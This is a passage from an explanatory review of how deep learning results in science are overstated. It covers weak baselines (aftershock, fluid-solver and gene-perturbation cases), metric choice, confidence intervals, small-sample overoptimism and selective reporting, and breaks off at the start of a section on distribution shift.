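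In *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026) found errors in 85.8% of 900 predicted sugar structures, most of them in handedness. They suggest that sugars are too rare in the training data. Another program, Boltz-1x, steers its predictions towards plausible chemistry. It cut handedness errors to 1%, but the share of structures with improperly shaped sugar units rose from 0.9% to 22.1%.

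### What to check before adopting an architecture

A domain researcher can start by listing which changes to an input should alter the answer and which should not, then make those changes to test cases. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. For example, a chemist would give the model a molecule and its mirror image. If the property should differ between the two but the model's outputs are always identical, more data will not help. Augmentation settings copied from a photography project need the same check.

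The next check is to remove the information that the architecture is meant to exploit, and retrain. For an image network, that means averaging away the spatial detail, as Oh and colleagues did. If the score barely changes, the network is not using that information, though the information may also be irrelevant to the task. A team with infrared scans but no stained slides could have found the warning sign this way. If a second kind of measurement exists for even some of the samples, training the same network on both is a stronger test.

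Useful comparisons for a pretrained model are an untrained copy of the same network, a much smaller network trained from scratch, and a simple established method. The researcher should also check whether the test data were in the pretraining data.

Finally, the team can retrain its chosen network with several random seeds and compare the copies under conditions expected in use, such as a new camera. This needs labelled data from those conditions, but not necessarily much. D'Amour and colleagues had 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, compared with 3,712 in their standard test set.

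## Missing and weak baselines

A network can suit its data, avoid every leak and shortcut, and still be pointless because a much simpler method would have scored just as well. Readers can't tell this from the network's test score alone, so if the hospital team reports an AUC of 0.85, they also need to know what other methods score on the same patients.

### What each comparison rules out

The weakest baseline is a trivial predictor. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as one that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. For the hospital, it could be the program that calls everybody healthy, which has an AUC of 0.5. A network that has a higher AUC has learned more than how common the disease is.

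A simple baseline is a model that anyone in the field could fit in an afternoon, such as a logistic regression on age and blood pressure. If the network beats it, a simple combination of a few familiar variables is not enough to explain the network's score.

A state-of-the-art comparison tests the network against the best existing method for the task, and beating that method shows that the field could not already do as well. A simple baseline is still necessary, because the best-known existing method may be no better than a simple one. Ellington and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of recommendation systems in which the researchers managed to reproduce seven neural networks, and simpler methods could often outperform six of them.

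Many papers offer ablations instead of baselines, in which a team removes parts of its own network and reports that the score falls. This shows that the parts help that network, but not that the task needs a neural network.

### How a baseline becomes weak

Often a team puts less effort into the baseline. It may try fifty versions of its network and run the logistic regression once, with default settings. Or it may borrow a model built for another purpose, like the regressions political scientists designed to explain past civil wars.

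A baseline can also lack information that the network had. Suppose the hospital's network receives the scan and the patient's age, while the regression receives only the age. The network's lead then shows that scans contain useful information, which may be what the team wants to claim. But it doesn't show that extracting this information takes deep learning. To show that, the team would also need to give the regression measurements from the scan, such as the size of a lesion.

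A team can exaggerate a network's speed advantage by running the baseline at needlessly high precision. Engineers simulate flowing air or water by dividing space into a grid and time into steps, and a finer grid makes the simulation more accurate but slower. In two dimensions, a grid four times coarser in each direction has 1/16 as many cells. The coarser simulation can usually also take time steps four times longer, so it needs about 1/64 of the computation. If a network is only as accurate as the coarse simulation, timing it against the fine one overstates its speed advantage about 64-fold.

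### The aftershock network

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, which can trigger aftershocks. Seismologists have often tried to predict where aftershocks will occur from the change in Coulomb failure stress, a measure of how much closer the earthquake has pushed nearby faults to slipping. *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) reported that a neural network did far better. The study divided the area around each of 199 earthquakes into cells and predicted which would contain at least one aftershock. On held-out data, the network had an AUC of 0.849, against 0.583 for Coulomb stress.

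The network had 12 inputs and six layers of 50 units. Each unit has one weight per input plus a constant, so the number of parameters is

$$50 \times (12+1) + 5 \times 50 \times (50+1) + (50+1) = 13{,}451.$$

The inputs were the absolute values of the six components of the stress change and the same six numbers with a minus sign, so half of them added no information.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced this result and then matched it with two parameters. (*Nature* published their comment that October as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.) They added up the absolute values of the six stress components to get a single number $x$ for each cell, and fitted a logistic regression:

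$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}x)}}.$$

Its AUC was 0.85. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cells, and $p$ rises steadily with $x$, so the regression ranks them exactly as $x$ does. The stress measure therefore gives the same AUC without fitting either parameter. Mignan and Broccardo point out that members of the original team had published AUCs of about 0.85 for such measures in 2017.

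They also tried a regression with three coefficients that used only the cell's distance from the rupture and the fault's average slip, with no stress calculations. Its AUC was 0.86. For a slip of one metre, it gives a cell 10 km away a score of 0.71 and a cell 100 km away a score of 0.19. In *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019), Mignan explains why the deep network had no advantage. Its data listed each cell as a separate row, with 12 columns of inputs and one for the label, so the network never received the map as an image and could not learn spatial patterns from it.

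In a published reply for the original team, Meade (2019) said that a simpler model's ability to approximate the network was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). The abstract partly supports this. It says that each of three simple stress measures explains more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions, but it also credits machine learning with improving the forecasts, and the only rival score it gives is for Coulomb stress. The finding that other stress measures beat Coulomb stress still holds, but the 2017 results show that researchers didn't need a deep network to discover it. Mignan suspects that even Coulomb stress would have reached about 0.85 if the team had assumed that each earthquake releases all the stress in its region, but calls this speculation.

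Separately, the data scientist Rajiv Shah accused the team, in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), of data leakage and of building a six-layer network without checking whether a simpler model would do. His published evidence of leakage was that the network's AUC was much higher on the test data than on the training data. *Nature* declined to correct the paper, on the grounds that the researchers wanted insight into the natural world and were not concerned "with details of the algorithm design". DeVries and Meade wrote to the journal that Shah's concerns had no scientific basis. They described themselves as earthquake scientists who had set out to gain insight into aftershock patterns and had succeeded.

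Shah's evidence justified an investigation but does not prove leakage, since the test earthquakes may simply have been easier to predict. A stress measure that cannot memorise anything also does equally well on the same test data, so leakage isn't needed to explain the network's score. The journal's reason for refusing is harder to defend. The team used the network's predictive performance as evidence that it had gained insight, so how the team built and tested the network was part of the science.

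Despite this episode, deep learning may still be useful for earthquake forecasting. Human Progress' *AI predicts how many earthquake aftershocks will strike* quotes a *Nature* report on three later deep-learning models that beat a leading conventional forecast, though only in limited situations.

### Solving fluid equations faster

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, the physicists McGreivy and Hakim (2024) showed that weak baselines are common in research that uses machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. They looked for every article up to April 2023 that both solved such an equation with machine learning and compared the model's speed with that of a standard numerical solver. All the models were neural networks. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, 4 reported doing worse and 2 had mixed results.

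McGreivy and Hakim then checked the 76 claims of success against two rules of fairness:

1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
2. Compare against a numerical method that is efficient for that particular equation.

They found that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, even though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Another 2 were questionable, and 14 seemed to make fair comparisons. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

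They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, mostly from highly cited articles. The stronger baseline beat the network in seven. These are five of the ten:

| Network | Rule broken | Reported speed | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1 | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional transport | 1 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
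| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | 1 | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned flow solver of Kochkov and colleagues | 2 | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Poisson solver of Tang and colleagues | 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The Fourier neural operator illustrates the first rule. In its developers' comparison, the standard solver took 2.2 seconds per simulation on a 256 × 256 grid and the network took 0.005 seconds. A more suitable solver matched the network's accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid. The network was still seven times faster than this solver, but it ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

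Kochkov and colleagues compared accuracy and speed properly but used an inefficient type of solver as the baseline. They later tested a better type and found that it was faster than a similar network.

Even a real speed advantage may not save time overall, because someone has to generate the training data and train the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting the number of runs $N$ at which the network breaks even. If the standard solver takes $t_B$ seconds per run and the network is $s$ times faster, then

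$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1 - 1/s)},$$

where the two costs in the numerator are also in seconds. Suppose a run takes 60 seconds, the training data took 60,000 seconds to generate and training took 36,000. A network that is seven times faster saves about 51 seconds per run and pays for itself after roughly 1,870 runs. An engineer who needs 200 runs should use the standard solver.

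Selective reporting makes the published record look even better. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know is slower than those solvers for this kind of problem. The abstract mentioned speed or the amount of computation required in 80% of the first group and 8% of the second.

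McGreivy and Hakim rated the baselines using their own judgment, so the ratings are open to dispute. They wrote to the articles' authors, received 15 replies covering 23 articles, and changed several ratings in response. Six of the replies disagreed with them. The reruns are stronger evidence than the ratings because anybody can repeat them with the public code. The review covers only fluid-related equations and leaves out weather and climate.

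### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched on

Biologists can switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They cannot test every combination, so they want models to predict the effects of the untested ones. Developers of several single-cell foundation models discussed in the previous section promoted them for this task.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other deep networks. One dataset recorded the effects of activating 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The baseline just added up the two single effects:

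$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_0$ is a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) in untreated cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after activating gene A or gene B. If those values are 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, the baseline predicts 3.5 for the pair. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this sum.

Biologists study pairs of genes largely to find interactions, where two genes together do more or less than their separate effects would suggest. Adding the separate effects can never predict an interaction. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore tested the networks on interactions too. No network did better than a baseline that always predicts the activity seen in untreated cells.

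They then tested some of the models on predicting the effects of perturbing genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a small linear model or the average of all the training perturbations. A linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different cell line consistently did best, so the data contained a pattern that the networks had not learned.

The papers that introduced these networks included baselines, but some were easy to beat. One was CPA, a network not designed to handle unseen genes. Another, the linear model in the scGPT paper, appears to have been set up so that it predicted no change for every unseen gene.

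Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check their code, so they are less likely to have handicapped the networks by mistake. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and their error measure soon drew criticism. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that common measures, such as the mean squared error, barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one. The study tested 13 measures on 14 datasets, using some predictions that should score well and others that should score badly. On the measures that reliably separated the two, deep networks beat the average, the untreated cells and the linear model, and sometimes even the sum of single effects.

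This objection is serious because most genes hardly respond to any one perturbation. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and actual activity on most datasets, with little difference between models. Scores were highest where the perturbation did almost nothing. But Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber explain in their workshop slides for EMBL (2025) that this metric has no obvious replacement. If researchers score all the genes, noise can swamp the signal. If they score only the genes that changed most, they leave out every gene that a model should have predicted would stay the same.

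*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) suggests that both sides are partly right. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the prediction tasks and did poorly on about 30%. On the tasks where the baselines did poorly, deep networks were better at predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response. Some of this advantage may come from how the tasks were selected, since a baseline is bound to look poor on tasks chosen because it failed on them.

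The most recent results are inconclusive. Li and colleagues compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures and found that the ranking depended on the measure and the strength of the perturbations, and that no method worked consistently on new cell types. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear baseline beat every deep variant tested on one widely used dataset. Deep networks probably capture something that the averages miss, but a biologist has no good reason yet to choose one without running the simple baselines on the same data with the same measure.

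### Surveys across many studies

Medical researchers ran into the same problem before deep learning became common in their field. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a patient's diagnosis or outcome. The reviewers extracted 282 comparisons and checked each for five sources of bias, such as testing the models improperly or giving the two methods different predictors.

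In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning performed better by an average of 0.34 on the scale $\ln\left(\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC})\right)$, about the same as raising an AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. In the 145 at low risk, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18, so a difference of about 0.03 in AUC either way is still possible.

These results are of little use for judging deep learning today. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded studies of images and signals, and the typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer. The lasting finding is that the newer methods appeared better only in the comparisons with design problems.

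Ellington and colleagues ran a similar check on 36 prediction tasks from deep learning papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. For each task, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5 the training data and asked it to write a reasonable baseline that would run within 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without pretrained networks. They kept the test labels hidden and scored the predictions separately.

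They measured how much of the published network's gain over a trivial predictor the baseline recovered:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}.$$

Suppose a trivial predictor has an accuracy of 0.50, the published network 0.90 and the baseline 0.88. The baseline's strength is then 0.38/0.40, or 95%. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better. If the errors are 10 for the trivial predictor, 4 for the network and 5 for the baseline, the strength is (5 − 10)/(4 − 10), or 83%. The result depends on the trivial predictor. If the trivial predictor in the first example had an accuracy of 0.80, the same baseline would have a strength of 0.08/0.10, or 80%.

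Ellington and colleagues ran the language model five times on each task and took the median. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published network. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, and counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. On six tasks, the baselines recovered less than half of the gain. All six used raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates instead of tables, although baselines did well on several other tasks with such inputs.

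The language model was free to train neural networks, and 47 of the 157 successful programs used PyTorch, a software library for building them. Another 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. "Simple" here means quick and cheap to build, so the result doesn't show that a third of deep-learning papers in top journals could have used a simple regression. A strength of 100% shows that the published design was unnecessary for reaching that score, but some other neural network may still have been needed.

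The 36 tasks are not a random sample of the literature either. Every paper was open access and had public data, and the researchers took the first set that covered eight fields and the journals they wanted. They compared the baselines with published scores instead of rerunning the networks, and the comparison sometimes used a reconstructed version of the original task. The language model had access to the published score for most tasks, and some of the papers or datasets may have been in its training data. The study is good evidence that strong baselines that need little compute were available for many prominent papers, but only a rough guide to how often that is true elsewhere.

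### Strict tests that deep learning passed

Deep learning has also beaten strong competition. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest collect proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only the amino-acid sequences and submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the protein backbone with a median error of about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next best entrant's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

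Weather forecasters have a similar test every day. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its network GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that forecast, began running its own neural network operationally alongside the physics-based model in February 2025. These networks still depend on physics-based models, which help to reconstruct the past weather the networks learn from and to estimate the current conditions each forecast starts from.

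Nobody in either case could weaken the baseline. At CASP, rival groups enter their own methods and have good reason to tune them well. In weather forecasting, the network has to beat a forecast that governments rely on and specialists have improved for decades, whereas the aftershock network had to beat one disputed stress measure. CASP entrants also could not look up the unpublished structures, and a forecaster issuing tomorrow's forecast cannot adjust the model to tomorrow's weather. Finally, both fields had agreed beforehand on how to measure success, which researchers studying gene perturbation still have not done.

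McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funders set up more contests like CASP, on problems that standard methods cannot solve and whose answers can be checked. Gene perturbation now has such a contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, and more than 1,200 teams submitted results in 2025. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures, though they had improved considerably on some. In the harder 2026 contest, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants must predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines without having trained their models on perturbation data from those lines, and the organisers supply no training set.

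## Metrics, small samples and uncertainty

Even when methods are compared fairly, the choice of metric can determine which one ranks first. Changing the metric changed the ranking of the models on 31% of Roth's datasets. Choosing a metric means deciding which errors matter most, and researchers often do so without noticing.

### A useless test with 99% accuracy

Suppose the hospital uses its network to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease. The network has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the ill people, and a specificity of 90%, so it clears 90% of the healthy ones.

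| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ill people | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 healthy people | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people, about 8%, are ill. The network is 90% accurate, while a program that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate.

Accuracy puts the useless program ahead because it counts a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad. The network finds 90 patients at the price of 990 false alarms, or 11 for each patient found. That is a good bargain if a false alarm means a second blood test and the disease kills people who are not treated early. It is a bad one if a false alarm means surgery. A metric called net benefit makes the judgement explicit:

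$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{true positives} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{w}\right),$$

where $w$ is the number of false alarms that doctors would accept to find one patient. With $w = 50$, the network is worth as much as finding 70 patients with no false alarms. With $w = 11$ it is worth nothing, and with $w = 5$ it does more harm than good.

Precision, the share of flagged people who are ill, depends heavily on how common the disease is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 50% in the hospital's original data, where 10% of patients are ill, and 90% in a study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people. Many studies balance their classes like this, so their precision is a poor guide to precision in screening.

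### Ranking, precision and probability

AUC does not change with prevalence, as long as the ill and healthy people stay similar. This makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it also means that AUC does not show what share of alarms are false. If the network's outputs follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a sensitivity and specificity of 90% correspond to an AUC of about 0.96, yet 11 out of 12 alarms are false when 1% of people are ill. AUC also averages over every threshold for flagging a patient, including thresholds that no doctor would use.

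A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) as the threshold changes, and researchers often report the area under it. This area gives more weight to the highest-ranked cases, which suits a chemist who can test only the 50 most promising compounds. Random guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence, which is 0.01 in the screening example and 0.5 in a balanced study, so areas from datasets with different prevalence are hard to compare.

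*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not always a better metric than the area under the ROC curve when one class is rare, although many researchers believe it is. It can also unduly favour models that improve mainly in groups where the condition is more common. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that the precision-recall curve is estimated imprecisely when the sample is small and the classes are very unbalanced, which is when people recommend it.

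Neither area measures whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients assigned a 20% risk turn out to be ill. Halving all its outputs would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

Balancing the classes has a similar effect. Suppose the team oversamples ill patients, in the training set only, until they make up half of it. The network then learns probabilities for a population in which half the people are ill. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in that population, but where 1% are ill, the odds are 9 × (1/99) = 1/11, a probability of about 8%. The team can correct the outputs with the same arithmetic or recalibrate the network on data with a realistic prevalence. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, though. Where 1% are ill, a program that assigned everybody a risk of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish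 ill patients from healthy ones.

### Guidance for medical images

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) gives the most extensive advice on metrics for image analysis. A consortium of 73 experts developed it through five workshops and nine surveys. Researchers first describe their problem in a "fingerprint", which includes how unbalanced the classes are, which errors are worse and how small the objects are, among other properties. They then follow a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of metrics.

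For classifying whole images, the consortium recommends several complementary metrics. AUC is the default for ranking, with average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve) as an alternative for unbalanced classes. Researchers should add a metric that explicitly weights errors if some are worse than others, and a calibration metric if people will rely on the predicted probabilities. They should also report confidence intervals for every metric.

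The advice matters even more for segmentation, in which a network outlines an object such as a tumour. The usual metric is the Dice score, which compares the predicted pixels $A$ with the true pixels $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Suppose a scan shows a tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 4 pixels. A network that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second has a Dice score of 2,000/2,004, or 0.998. A doctor who needs to find every tumour needs a metric that counts tumours rather than pixels. Maier-Hein and colleagues also suggest pairing Dice with a measure of how well the outlines match, because radiotherapy planning needs exact edges. They advise against choosing a metric just because the network was trained to optimise it.

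No experiment can establish which metric is best for a problem, so these recommendations rest on expert agreement. *MeshMetrics* (2025) describes fixing a bug in the accompanying software, which ignored the physical size of pixels in one of the outline measures.

### How far chance can move a score

Any metric would come out differently on another set of patients. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ independent cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 80% accuracy on 100 cases,

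$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08,$$

so the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving its width takes four times as many cases, and narrowing it to plus or minus one point takes about 6,100.

The number of cases in the rarer class often limits how precisely a study can measure performance. If a hospital's test set has 200 patients but only 20 are ill, a network that finds 18 of them has a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. If its AUC is 0.85, a standard formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.96, which ranges from mediocre to excellent.

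Papers seldom report confidence intervals. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. Only one paper reported confidence intervals, while 83% claimed to beat the state of the art. The team could estimate the missing intervals for 77 papers. The median interval for the best method was 0.03 wide on the Dice scale, while the median gap between the best two methods was 0.01.

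The winning methods may still have been better, because both methods in each comparison ran on the same images. A difficult image tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score alone. The papers should have given an interval for that difference, calculated from the score differences on each image.

Several members of the Metrics Reloaded consortium have since tested how reliable confidence intervals are. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 24 imaging tasks, reaching that coverage took from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and the method of calculating the interval. Metrics that give every class equal weight needed more cases than metrics that pool all cases, presumably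 because rare classes contribute few cases.

### Why cross-validation intervals are too narrow

Teams with little data usually cross-validate, then calculate an interval as though the errors were independent. But the errors tend to rise and fall together, because the networks are trained on mostly the same patients. With 1,000 patients and ten folds, any two networks share 800 of their 900 training patients, and an unusual patient is in the training data of nine of the ten networks. The variation within one dataset therefore understates how much the average error would change with 1,000 new patients.

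Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a study with 90 cases and 1,000 features in *Cross-validation*. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. On real tabular data, Roth found that 95% intervals calculated in a common way contained the true value only 55% of the time.

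Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation as a remedy. It repeats the whole cross-validation inside each training portion and compares the result with the score on the held-out fold, which shows how far off such estimates typically are. This gave roughly correct intervals in many of their examples, but it multiplies the number of models to train, which is a serious drawback for deep networks.

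### Smaller studies report higher accuracy

In published studies of psychiatric brain scans, models trained on larger samples tend to be less accurate, even though more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, plotted the accuracy of models that detect schizophrenia against sample size. Small studies reached 90% or more. Above 50 people per group, the best results declined steadily, to below 70% for studies with more than 150 per group.

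The same pattern appears in research on depression. Many small studies reported accuracies of 80% or more, but when 49 teams competed in 2018 on brain scans from 2,240 people, they reached only 60% to 65%, according to *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021). *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern among 51 models that detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment from speech.

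One explanation is chance combined with selective publication. Flint and colleagues trained a model on 1,254 people and tested it on random subsets of other people. Overall accuracy was 61%, but it ranged from 35% to 95% on test sets of 20 people and from 51% to 79% on test sets of 100. When they instead varied the size of the training set and always tested on 300 people, they found no systematic overestimation.

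In this experiment, 30% of the 20-person tests gave an accuracy of 70% or more. By the formula for the standard error, a 500-person test of the same model would almost never do so. Small studies will therefore look better than large ones if researchers or journals discard unimpressive results. Without that selection, chance would not produce this difference, because it lowers scores as often as it raises them.

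Overfitting to the test data could produce the same slope even if every study were published, because it inflates scores most in small samples.

Schnack and Kahn favour a third explanation, that small samples are more uniform. A small study can apply strict criteria and recruit from one clinic, whereas a large one must accept more varied patients. The small study's high score may then be correct for its narrow group but not for other patients. In their theoretical model, testing on patients who share only half of the telltale brain differences lowers accuracy by about 16 points.

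Flint and colleagues drew all their subsets at random from the same pool, so uniformity cannot explain their results. Chance alone can produce very high scores, though uniform samples may also contribute in published studies. More varied samples don't always make prediction worse. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) cites an autism study in which pooling data from several sites improved it.

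Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to work backwards from published scores to the accuracy that a field could really achieve. They model a team's accuracy with $n$ cases as

$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy with unlimited data, $\alpha n^{\beta}$ is the shortfall from having too little data (so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative), and $\zeta/\sqrt{n}$ is the inflation from overfitting. The noise also shrinks as $n$ grows. They assume that only results above some threshold get published, and fit the parameters to those results.

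| Detecting from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |

The method recovered the true curve in simulations, and two of the three large studies fall within its intervals. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism study's model could be improved, but their estimate may be too high. The method also cannot determine which cause matters most. It has no term for uniform samples, and if $\beta$ is close to −0.5, its terms for learning and overfitting have the same shape and are hard to tell apart.

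### Many versions, one published score

Deep learning gives researchers unusual freedom to find a lucky result. Five architectures, four step sizes, five random seeds and three stopping points make 300 versions of a network. Suppose a team tests ten versions on 100 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average, and the best of a hundred such versions about 90%. Real versions share many mistakes, so picking the best inflates the score less, but Roth's results on picking seeds show that some inflation remains.

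Varoquaux used brain scans of a person looking at faces and places to show how trying many analyses on a small sample can produce high accuracy by chance. He swapped the labels in every other session, so there was nothing to learn, and ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. Accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best combination reached 71% with only four. A researcher who reported only that combination could have published the result as a real finding.

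Researchers can also choose which metrics to report. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) sampled 101 papers for *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* and found that the number of performance metrics ranged from one to nine per paper. This variation doesn't prove that anyone chose a metric because of the result it gave, but readers usually can't rule that out.

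In preregistration, a team publishes its plan before it sees any test results. Because the team can't name the final network in advance, the plan can list the versions it will try, the rule for choosing between them on validation data, and the main metric. The team can't quietly switch metrics later. Preregistration doesn't fix a small sample or prevent a network from learning a shortcut. Roth calls the practice uncommon in papers on machine learning methods.

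Training a model with several seeds and reporting the average removes the benefit of a lucky seed. But the spread between seeds is not a confidence interval for performance on new patients, because the team tests every trained model on the same people. With only 100 test patients, an uncertainty of about eight points remains even after a thousand seeds.

Testing the chosen network once, on untouched data, removes the bias that comes from picking the version with the best score. Someone outside the team can hold the test labels to ensure the test is run only once. The team also has to publish the score even if it is disappointing, because the same bias reappears across studies if only good scores are published.

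### When there are only a few patients

A strict minimum sample size would rule out research on rare conditions and on people who are hard to recruit. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* describes experiments with autistic adults in which a single data point can take four hours of a researcher's time and six of the participant's. The sample needed also depends on the question. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* analysed 63 studies and found that even some of the strongest local differences between people take more than 500 participants to detect. Fewer than 50 can be enough when researchers combine many brain areas or compare the same people across tasks. But detecting an effect is easier than measuring a model's accuracy precisely.

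A small study can still support a modest claim. If a model classifies 28 of 30 people correctly, and half of them are ill, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 98%. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it is strong evidence that the scans contain information about the disease, but the interval is too wide to establish an accuracy of 93%. Schnack and Kahn accept small samples for pilot studies and groups that are difficult to study, but say that such samples cannot support conclusions about clinical use.

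Researchers can also make better use of the patients they have. Berisha and colleagues recommend choosing a few features from existing theory instead of extracting thousands, or learning features from large collections of unlabelled recordings. Flint and colleagues found that their simple linear model did not improve with more than about 30 training cases, so a team using a similar model could save most of its patients for testing. A deep network trained from scratch would probably need more training cases. Varoquaux recommends pooling data from several studies. If privacy rules prevent that, a team can publish its trained model and let other hospitals test it on their own patients.

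## Results that fail in other places and populations

Testing a model on 100,000 patients from one hospital would make the margin of error tiny, but the score would still describe only that hospital's patients in the years the data were collected. Data from other places may differ from the data the model was built on, which researchers call distribution shift.

### Three ways the data can change

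Let $x$ stand for what a model receives about a patient and $y$ for the outcome. The mix of the two in a population can be written in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

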